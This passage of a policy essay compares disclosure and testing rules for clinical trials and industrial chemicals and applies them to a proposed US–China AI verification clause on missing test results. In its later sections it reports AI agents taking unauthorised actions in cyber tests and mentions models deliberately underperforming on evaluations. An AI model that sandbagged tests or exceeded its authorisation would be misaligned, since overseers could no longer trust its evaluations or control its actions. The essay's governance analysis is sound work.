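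Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre measured compliance with the new rules in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). By September 2019, 4,209 trials had passed their reporting deadline. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% in total. Companies complied more often than universities, and compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018.

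More recent figures cover narrower groups of trials. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2024) examined one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, and for 177 of the other 687 completed trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) examined universities with almost no legal duty to post results. They had left 1,468 overdue trials without results in the registry. The researchers could identify only four that broke the American law, but thought the true number was much higher because a US court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017.

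| Trials | Legal duty to post results | Share with results in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,209 trials due under the US law by September 2019 | Yes | 64% |
| 124 diabetes drug trials | Yes | 89% |
| 687 other trials of the same drugs | No | 26% |
| 1,091 trials at California universities | Some | 46% |
| About 1,630 trials at British universities | Very few | 10% |

The two rows on diabetes drugs make the best comparison because the drugs are the same. The difference of 63 percentage points suggests that the duty works even when nobody pays a fine. But part of the difference probably comes from who ran the trials. Among all trials of these drugs, sponsors posted results for 46% of those with industry funding and 11% of those without. A company seeking American approval is more likely to fall under the law and to employ staff who handle the paperwork.

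Many of the missing results had been reported elsewhere, so a reader who treated every empty entry as a hidden failure would often have been wrong. In the California group, researchers had reported 58% of trials somewhere within two years and 81% within five, counting journal articles and conference posters. Universities also often had no one in charge of reporting. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which only 35% of American academic organizations had a policy on reporting results.

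Some sponsors do seem to evade the duty. The deadline depends on a completion date that the sponsor enters. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites research that found sponsors leaving finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosure. The fixed reporting date proposed earlier for AI test runs would prevent this.

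### Fewer positive results

Registration also appears to have changed what researchers reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American public funder, paid more than $500,000 a year for each trial. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. One trial in each group found harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

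Kaplan and Irvin favour the explanation that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. A heart trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of an artery, and one of these may improve by chance. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and about a quarter of their papers named no main outcome. All the later trials had been registered, and their papers all named one.

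Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to switch their main outcome to that measure, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on how many of the 2 successful trials are among the 12. That range is close to the earlier period's 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments, which would make a benefit harder to show, is an unlikely cause. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but this should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. A shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested previously studied treatments.

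Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves less room for an extra drug to help. NHLBI staff also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect.

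The timing raises a further doubt, because ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Their researchers can't have registered before the work began, although they may have done so before they saw the results. The sample also can't be used to measure the effect of the journal rule or the 2007 law, because the results changed before either one.

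Disappointing results are common in very large trials anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That share is well above the 2 in 25 for the later NHLBI trials, so size alone probably doesn't explain their results.

### Did researchers run fewer trials?

A lower share of positive results doesn't mean less testing. If anything, it suggests that researchers kept running trials that could embarrass them.

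Kaplan and Irvin list 30 trials that appeared between 1975 and 1996, or about 1.4 a year, and 25 that appeared between 2000 and 2012, or about 1.9 a year. Some of the later trials shared a grant, and counting each grant once leaves 19, or about 1.5 a year. So the NHLBI's large heart trials don't seem to have become rarer after registration. This is weak evidence, because inflation made it easier for later trials to pass the $500,000 threshold. A public institute also has little to lose from a negative result, so it's the kind of sponsor a disclosure duty should deter least.

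Across the wider field, Stephan Ehrhardt and colleagues' *Trends in National Institutes of Health Funding for Clinical Trials Registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) reports 9,321 newly registered trials in 2006 and 18,400 in 2014. The number with industry funding rose by 43%. These figures rule out a collapse in testing after the 2007 law, but not a smaller deterrent effect. Registration was becoming more common during those years, and nobody knows how many trials companies would have started without the law.

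A more informative study would compare the trials the law covers with the early-stage trials it exempts, before and after 2007. If disclosure deters testing, the number of covered trials should have grown more slowly. Nobody seems to have published a convincing comparison.

Even that study would be little help in learning whether drug companies would stop testing altogether, because since 1962 American law has required them to show that a new drug works before selling it, which in practice means running trials. Dahm and colleagues' model of a drug company that skips its test fits better after approval, when a company can choose whether to compare its drug with a rival's or look for a rare side effect. Studies that lump all trials together would miss a decline in these later trials.

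### A duty to hand over what exists

Most industrial chemicals faced no such requirement. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers the chemicals in products such as paints, plastics and cleaning fluids, but not drugs, food or pesticides. A company that wants to make a new chemical must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts. The notice gives the chemical's identity, its uses, the expected output and any test data the company has. Until 2016, a company could begin production if EPA took no action within the review period.

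The company had to hand over data it had but didn't have to produce any, and silence had almost no consequences. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), a study for Congress, found at least one item of toxicity information in 53% of 740 early notices, but test information about cancer, birth defects or mutations in only 17%. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported EPA's estimate that about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. The two studies counted different things, so they don't establish that testing fell.

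EPA filled the gaps by comparing each new chemical with similar ones already tested. The method worked well for some properties and badly for others. In one study of polymers, it correctly predicted toxicity to rainbow trout but was wrong about the effect on algae in roughly a quarter of cases.

EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce it in large amounts with substantial exposure. It therefore often needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could require companies to test it. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), EPA had obtained complete test data for just six chemicals since the law's enactment. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

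After production began, a company still had to tell EPA if it learned of a substantial risk, but it could normally keep a reassuring study to itself unless EPA wrote a special rule. Companies therefore had little to gain from a good test result and risked trouble from a bad one. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, complained that EPA treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

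Companies sometimes chose to learn more about the more worrying chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment found toxicity data more often in notices for consumer products than in other notices, and less often for polymers, which are usually less hazardous. One reason may be that EPA could ask for more data or restrict a suspicious chemical, so submitting no data was riskier for some chemicals than for others. Yet about 30% of notices for non-polymer consumer chemicals with planned output above 10,000 kilograms a year contained no toxicity data.

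A voluntary programme eventually did more than EPA's power to order tests. In 1998 EPA, industry and environmental groups began a scheme for chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. By 2005 companies had begun to provide data on about 2,800 of them, but nobody had agreed to test another 300. The scheme listed the chemicals by name, so outsiders could see which ones had no sponsor.

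### Wagner's case that the law rewarded ignorance

Companies had reasons to avoid tests besides the disclosure duty, which may not have been the main one. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, blamed the rules that govern lawsuits. A person who develops cancer decades after using a product has to prove that the product caused it. That claim may fail for lack of evidence if the manufacturer never tested the product, whereas a test that found a risk would supply evidence against the manufacturer. Even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer.

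Wagner drew on a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The council estimated that no toxicity information existed for 76% to 82% of ordinary commercial chemicals, depending on production volume. The figure was 38% for pesticides and their ingredients, and 25% for drugs and their ingredients. Regulators generally require tests before a company can sell a pesticide or a drug, so the difference is consistent with companies testing mainly when they have to. The difference probably overstates the effect of the requirement, because a company has to study a drug's effects on the body to develop it at all.

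Wagner also described reasons not to test that have nothing to do with disclosure or lawsuits. A full test for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Customers tended to assume that products were safe, so they wouldn't pay more for a tested one, and competitors could use the results for free. A company might therefore have skipped the test even if the law had let it hide the results. The American record shows that companies can do very little testing for decades under a disclosure duty, but it doesn't show how much testing the duty prevented.

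Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now formally decide what risk each new chemical poses before production starts, and it can order tests without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. If it has too little information to judge, it must restrict the chemical. A missing test can therefore delay a product or limit its use, although the law still requires no minimum set of tests for new chemicals.

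The reform has led to delays. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) cites an earlier finding that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for decisions less than 10% of the time. A company that had done every sensible test could wait in the same queue as one that had done none, which weakens the incentive to test.

### No data, no market

The European Union chose a stricter rule for both old and new chemicals. Under its 2006 REACH regulation, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in amounts of at least one tonne a year. The registration must include prescribed safety data, and larger tonnages require more data. The rule is known as "no data, no market" because a company can't legally sell an unregistered substance.

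Suppose a chemical is worth $10 million to its maker, the tests cost $300,000, and there is a 10% chance that they reveal a danger that keeps it off the market. The expected value of testing is 0.9 × $10 million − $0.3 million = $8.7 million. Under the old American law, the company could skip the tests and get the full $10 million, provided EPA didn't object. Under REACH, it gets nothing without the data, so it tests.

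If a chemical is worth only $200,000, testing it would lose the company $120,000 on average, so the company drops it. With these costs and odds, companies withdraw any chemical worth less than about $333,000 from the market without testing it.

Reporting clearly rose under REACH. By May 31, 2018, the last deadline for existing substances, 13,620 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* (2016) describes the effort as the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history.

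New testing rose less than these numbers suggest, because companies could submit studies from their own archives and fill some fields with results from a similar substance, a method known as read-across. *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method* recalls a prediction that full compliance would require an enormous number of test animals. Testing used fewer animals than predicted, partly because companies registered fewer chemicals than expected. Some substances may have been too unprofitable to test, as in the example, but the original forecast may also have been too high.

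The quality of the files was poor. In 2016 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) carried out 183 new compliance checks and sent 168 requests for missing information (Citeline, *ECHA Report*, 2017), or about nine requests for every ten checks. ECHA tends to check files it has reason to worry about, so the share of all files missing information was probably lower.

Figures for 2021 to 2025, summarized by the consultancy CIRS Group in *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026), give a different impression. ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 files and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 missing items, or between five and six per decision. At most 12% of the files led to such a decision, but this doesn't show how many were deficient, and the summary still refers to substantial non-compliance in many files. After five years, the checks had covered about a third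 of the substances with the highest tonnages.

In practice, the rule has been closer to "no file, no market", since a company with an incomplete file could register its substance and sell it while ECHA worked through the backlog. *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* (2021) attributes the gaps to weak monitoring and enforcement rather than to the data requirements themselves. Officials had procedures for obtaining the missing data, but these took so much time and staff that they often failed. Stronger rules aren't imminent, since the European Commission dropped its plan for a full revision of REACH in April 2026 (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026).

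The comparison between the United States and Europe supports requiring companies to generate data rather than only to hand over what they have. The comparison is imperfect, because European regulators had required tests for new chemicals since the early 1980s, well before REACH. Testing duties may also reduce the number of new products. Companies registered an average of 361 new substances a year in the EU in 2021–25, while American companies introduced more than 700 new chemicals a year around 2005. These figures can't be used to measure REACH's effect, because they come from different decades and the EU figure leaves out substances below one tonne.

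### Where a state isn't like a company

REACH and drug approval rely on a regulator that can keep a product off the market, but no international body can stop a state from using an AI model on its own territory. Other states can keep the model out of their own markets, which would matter to a developer that wants foreign customers, but not to an army or to a laboratory that uses the model only for its own research.

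If a company drops a chemical because the tests cost too much, people stop being exposed to it, but a developer that decides not to release an AI model for the same reason can still run it internally, where a dangerous ability may go unmeasured. The developer would satisfy a rule tied to release without doing the test, while a rule tied to training or first use would still require it.

Disclosure duties would also probably work less well on states than they did on drug companies. Drug companies have to run trials to earn anything from a new drug, so a duty to report those trials can't easily make them stop. A government that already has a working AI model has no comparable need for an approved result. It is more like an American chemical company before 2016, which could start production with no test data on file if nobody objected in time.

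## Putting the rules together in an AI agreement

Drug companies run trials because they need the results, and an AI agreement would have to give states a similar need for safety results. Researchers have already drafted one AI agreement in full and studied how states could check each other's tests. Their proposals contain little on how to interpret a missing result.

### What the drafts leave open

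*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Article XIII would let an international technical body order tests of models that parties train within these limits. The body's own officials would run the tests, and it may give the parties a summary. The results would help the body decide whether the limits need changing.

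Because officials run the tests, a state can't leave a bad score out of its report. But officials may not get a usable result, for instance because the model refused every question or the owner supplied a damaged copy. Article XIII doesn't specify how to treat the model in that case.

Article X allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no state must accept more than 20 inspections a year. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. A web version of the draft, *Article X*, requires only a majority, but with two members both would still have to agree. Neither version has a rule on what other parties may conclude when a member blocks an inspection.

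Scher and colleagues wrote adverse defaults into other articles. Parties must count a broken AI chip as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed. If the body can't verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Perhaps the drafters saw no need for a similar rule on tests, since a missing score would only leave the body less informed about where to set its limits.

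Their commentary also cites a precedent for reporting on every test. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play the recordings. Each side could watch the other's missiles fly, so it knew when a recording was due. Satellites can't observe AI tests, so the parties to an AI agreement would not have this way of knowing when a report was due.

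*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could check each other's commitments and how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Its summary has no rule for a state that makes no claim and so gives the others nothing to check.

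### Proving that a reported test is genuine

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties in trusting a test result that another state reports. The tester has to examine the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. The paper concludes that a self-reported result gives "very little confidence on its own".

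One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware then signs a record linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.

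The prototype ran a small, compressed model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). An AI chip without the sealed environment did the same work for $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable AI chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost. Users also have to trust the maker of the sealed hardware, in this case Amazon, which Beijing is very unlikely to accept.

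Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that trust. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model earns a stated score without revealing the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of this general kind as needing more research, because they would take far too much computation for the largest models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces full proofs with statistical spot checks, which cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

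All these methods authenticate only the runs that a developer chooses to submit. If a developer runs a test five times and submits the best run, the proof will be valid, but other states will learn nothing about the remaining four. If the developer never runs the test, there is no run to authenticate. An agreement therefore needs rules about missing results even if the technology works perfectly.

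### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative text doesn't come from any existing draft. Annex A would list the required tests, and Annex B would contain a schedule of pessimistic values like the one proposed earlier.

1. **Testing floor.** Each party shall ensure that developers run the tests in Annex A on every version of a model above an agreed size, before anyone outside the development team uses it.
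2. **Registration.** The tester shall register each run with the Technical Body before starting it, and shall keep the logs for ten years.
3. **Fields and reason codes.** By the due date, the party shall complete every field of the reporting template or enter a reason code. A reason code does not count as a result.
4. **Time to correct.** The Technical Body shall query any gap within 2 days. The party shall then have 10 days to correct it without penalty.
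5. **Substitute value.** From the due date until a valid result arrives, other parties shall apply the value in Annex B. They shall do so to encourage reporting, and shall not infer that the party has broken this agreement.
6. **Alternative proof.** The party may replace the substitute value through a new run under inspection, or through a statement from a cleared inspector who has read the result.
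7. **Limited penalties.** A party that has supplied neither a result nor alternative proof after 60 days shall lose its vote until it does. A party that deletes logs shall lose its vote for 90 days unless it shows that the loss was accidental. Both shall still receive safety alerts. No party may use force in response to an omission alone.

A duty to disclose can discourage testing, so the testing floor requires a minimum set of tests. It applies before a model is first used, so it also covers models that a developer keeps in-house. A poor state might have no laboratory that can run 40 tests, so the Technical Body would have to run some for it.

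Annex A will also go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change some limits immediately in an emergency, but any such change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The same procedure could be used to add new tests to Annex A.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 follow the earlier proposals on registration and reason codes. Paragraph 4 delays the penalty but not the substitute value, so a state gains nothing by answering slowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states at most 10 days to reply to a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose 5 days because digital technology moves faster, and they think even that may be too long. Ten days seems reasonable here because the model counts as dangerous in the meantime.

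Paragraph 5 states its purpose and contains no accusation of breach, which should discourage a tribunal from softening the value or demanding conclusive proof. Paragraph 6 gives an honest state a way out that doesn't depend on old records, which Iraq lacked. The ban on using force over an omission also comes from Iraq's experience.

### Four states under the clause

Suppose four states each have a model ready for sale on the day its report is due. Foreign sales of each model are worth 1 point a day for 200 days, until a newer model replaces it. The result at issue, whether reported or missing, is from the practice-network test, on which a success rate of 30% counts as dangerous. This is a critical test, so Annex B treats a missing result as a dangerous one.

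Other parties keep a dangerous model out of their markets until its owner has added safeguards and passed a new test. Adding the safeguards takes 40 days, and each test deducts 5 points. The numbers are invented.

State A runs the test, finds a success rate of 40% and reports it on time. It pays for two tests and loses 40 days of sales, or 50 points in all.

State B enters "not run" because its only suitable laboratory was busy. Inspectors test the model 30 days later. State B loses 35 points if the model passes and 80 if it fails, because failure adds safeguards and a second test. If State B had tested on time, it would have lost 5 points for a pass or 50 for a failure, so the delay adds 30 points to the loss either way.

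State C has a reassuring score of 4%, but leaves the field blank because rivals would learn from it how little its models can do in a cyberwar. The Technical Body sends a query on day 2. A cleared inspector reads the result and confirms on day 12 that the model passed. State C loses 17 points, and would have lost 5 if it had invited the inspector before the due date. If it had refused to let an inspector in, it would have lost all 200 points of sales, the cost of the test and eventually its vote.

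State D registers and runs the test but deletes the logs and reports nothing. The serial number shows that a run took place. Inspectors repeat the test 30 days later and find the same 40% that State D found. State D loses 85 points because it pays for three tests and misses 70 days of sales. It also can't vote for 90 days.

| State | What it did | Loss | Loss if it had tested and reported on time |
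|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reported a bad result | 50 | 50 |
| B | Entered "not run" | 35 if the model passes, 80 if it fails | 5 or 50 |
| C | Left a good result blank for secrecy | 17 | 5 |
| D | Deleted the logs of a bad result | 85 and its vote | 50 |

States B, C and D would all have done better by testing and reporting on time. Even a state that expects a bad result should test, because it would lose 200 points of sales if it never tested and only 50 if it had a fixable failure.

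If no safeguard can make the model acceptable, however, a state that tests and fails loses 205 points, 5 more than if it had not tested, because the test itself uses up 5 points. Losing the vote must therefore take more than 5 points from the state to make testing the better choice. This penalty is far smaller than those needed to deter well-hidden runs, because everyone can see that a required result is missing.

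In this example, the incentive to comply comes mostly from the risk of losing foreign sales. For military models and those kept for internal research, the penalty under the clause is little more than the loss of a vote, so the testing floor depends mainly on domestic law and on how much the state values staying in the agreement.

### Keeping a bad result reportable

State D could also delete the logs, withdraw the version it tested, spend 40 days preparing a safer one, and report only the new version's good result. It would lose 50 points and its vote, so State A still does slightly better by being honest.

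But publishing a bad result may lead to other losses. Suppose State A loses another 15 points when customers leave and 45 when a rival government uses the result as an excuse for tariffs. State A then loses 110 points in total by reporting honestly. If a vote is worth 20 points, it would lose only 70 by using State D's trick, and other states would never learn about the 40%.

An agreement could protect a state that reports a bad result on time and keeps the model off the market until it is safe. Other parties would promise not to add trade measures or treat the result as a breach. State A would then avoid the tariffs but still lose customers, for a total loss of 65 points, again less than 70.

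Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested a similar safe harbour to encourage developers to disclose risks early. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that lawyers bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It also warns against blanket immunity for anyone who meets a certification standard.

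Protecting a report means that other states give up some leverage over a developer that built something dangerous, so the protection should cover only the report and not any damage the model causes. It should also depend on complete logs. Otherwise, developers have an incentive not to write dangers down, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues about safety-critical industries generally.

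Britain has shown that a government body will publish unwelcome findings. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, 2026 that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. The tests caused no known harm. But the agents used models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and a government may find it easier to publish bad news about another country's products.

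### Confidential reports and joint tests

State C's problem was secrecy, so it would benefit from a confidential channel to the Technical Body. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop favoured several tiers of disclosure, with general findings for a wide audience and sensitive details only for trusted technical bodies. Under the clause, other states could learn that a model passed, but only one inspector would know the exact score.

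This works only if the body can withhold information from its most powerful members. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That requirement is in tension with Article XIII, which offers parties a summary of test results. Under such a rule, a confidential report from Beijing would reach Washington, and State C would do better to leave the field blank.

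Even harmless-looking data can reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that a series of routine compliance records could show how quickly a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI may later extract more from stored records. Daley would let the inspected party check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Deleting confidential records early would also help protect secrets, but then nobody could use those records to investigate an old result. Confidentiality also means that the public has to take the inspector's word that a model passed.

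Joint tests would help State B, which had no free laboratory, and would make it harder to file weak tests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two competing companies can come that close to an agreement, two governments might reach one for a few models already on sale, which have fewer secrets left to protect.

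Unreleased models are harder to test. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have verified, where each could run computations without exposing its secrets. They judge that states can't reliably verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Until then, inspectors would have to work at the developer's site, where they might learn more than the test result.

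Joint testing also spreads knowledge of how to bring out a dangerous ability. If American and Chinese chemists work together to get nerve-agent instructions out of a model, both sides learn which prompts succeed. The parties could begin with tests of computer attacks on simulated networks, although these would also spread dangerous knowledge to some degree.

### Would states sign it?

In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 inspections a year for each party is nearly three times the number the United States wanted.

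Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps China permanently in second place. The clause avoids that objection because it doesn't limit what either country may build. But it gives the leading country a reason to object, because the country with the better models has more to reveal. Daley points out that a country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to join even a system that only gives warning.

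Either government could accept the clause without trusting the other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A score above an agreed threshold is one such warning sign, and each state can apply the brake on its own by keeping the model out of its market.

The two countries could also start separately. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course. Each government could apply the same template and the same presumption to its own developers for a year and compare the error rates, before either had to report a score to the other. This would show whether the deadlines and codes work, though it wouldn't satisfy a suspicious rival.

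### Weak tests

A state could meet the minimum testing requirement with poor tools and too little effort. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced AI system, especially if it is deliberately underperforming.

The Technical Body can still catch crude cases by having an independent laboratory repeat some runs. If a state reports 14 break-ins in 200 attempts and the laboratory gets 40 in 200, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 7,000 comparisons. The state's run then counts as invalid and the substitute value applies.

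Repeating even a sample of runs can make this risky. If 8 of a model's 40 tests are that weak and the laboratory repeats 4 at random, it has a 61% chance of picking at least one of the weak ones. But the laboratory might miss an ability that neither team knows how to bring out, and reporting rules can't fix that.

### A rival that exploits the presumption

A government could use the presumption to keep out a competitor. It might challenge every reason code, reject every inspector the other side proposes, and keep a harmless model off its market for most of its 200 days. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban used genuine uncertainty in this way. A large underground cavity can muffle an explosion, and they treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

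The clause limits the damage, because a valid result ends the presumption and nobody may treat the substitute value as proof of a breach. It still needs a deadline for deciding whether a result or alternative proof is valid. If the Technical Body misses the deadline, the model could enter the market provisionally. That would protect its owner from delay but might admit a dangerous model because inspectors hadn't finished their review. For the few critical tests, it would be safer to keep the model off the market and compensate the owner if it later passes.

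### Who would judge?

If the Executive Council consisted of the United States and China, it would usually be judging disputes that involved one of its own members. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that any talks between the two on AI safety are vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and relative advantage. A body that both governments regard as neutral seems unlikely to exist soon.

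The adverse-inference clause reduces the number of decisions that require judgment. If a party misses a deadline, the value comes from a table and applies without a vote. Someone still has to decide whether a run was valid or whether a party used a "not applicable" code honestly. For these questions, two laboratories, one chosen by each side, could examine the same model. If their results differed, the more worrying one would stand until they resolved the difference.

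Schnabl and colleagues similarly suggest running the same test on sealed machines from several vendors, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. They acknowledge that a flaw in any one machine could leak the model or the questions.

*Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out treaty inspections in China, alongside Chinese nuclear bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. These bodies aren't independent, but the arrangement has still produced a working system of technical checks. Inspectors under an AI agreement would probably ask to see things that are more commercially and militarily sensitive than what nuclear inspectors see.

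### Two simpler alternatives

Governments could instead report voluntarily, which costs little, needs no new institution and could start now. Voluntary disclosure can encourage more testing than a strict duty to disclose, as an earlier section showed, because a state can keep a bad result to itself. But other states would then have to guess what each omission means, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

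Alternatively, inspectors could run every required test, as in Article XIII. A state could not then hide a bad score or choose an easy test. The workload would be large but not impossible. If 20 states each had three models and each model required 40 tests, inspectors would run 2,400 tests a year. If a quarter of those tests each took one team a week, the body would need about 13 teams working 48 weeks a year. If each model had four new versions a year, the body would need 50 teams.

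| | Voluntary reporting | The clause | Tests run wholly by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a test takes place | Each state | The agreement | The inspectors |
| Meaning of a missing result | Each reader decides | Set by the schedule | Undefined in Article XIII |
| Hiding a bad result | Easy | Costly if the test is required | Hard if inspectors know about the model |
| Access for foreigners | None | For disputes, secrets and repeat tests | To every covered model |
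| Main weakness | Selective reporting | Weak tests and models used only at home | Secrecy and staffing |

Access is the main difficulty with inspector-run tests. Scher and Thiergart note that an effective test may require retraining a model or looking inside it. Few governments would let foreign inspectors do that to all their models. The draft treaty's ban on large training runs makes this easier to accept, since the most powerful new models wouldn't exist.

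It seems better for developers to run most of the tests the clause requires, while inspectors run a handful of critical ones and repeat a sample of the rest. At five critical tests per model, inspectors would need to run 300 critical tests to cover one version of each model in the example's 20 states. Reporting could be voluntary for a trial period while the parties build the registry and train the inspectors. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

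Inspectors would also need a rule about missing results. If they can't get the model to run at a data centre, someone has to decide whether the model's owner may keep using it until the inspectors return. A sentence like paragraph 5 would settle that, and Scher and colleagues could add one to Article XIII as easily as they wrote the rule about broken chips.
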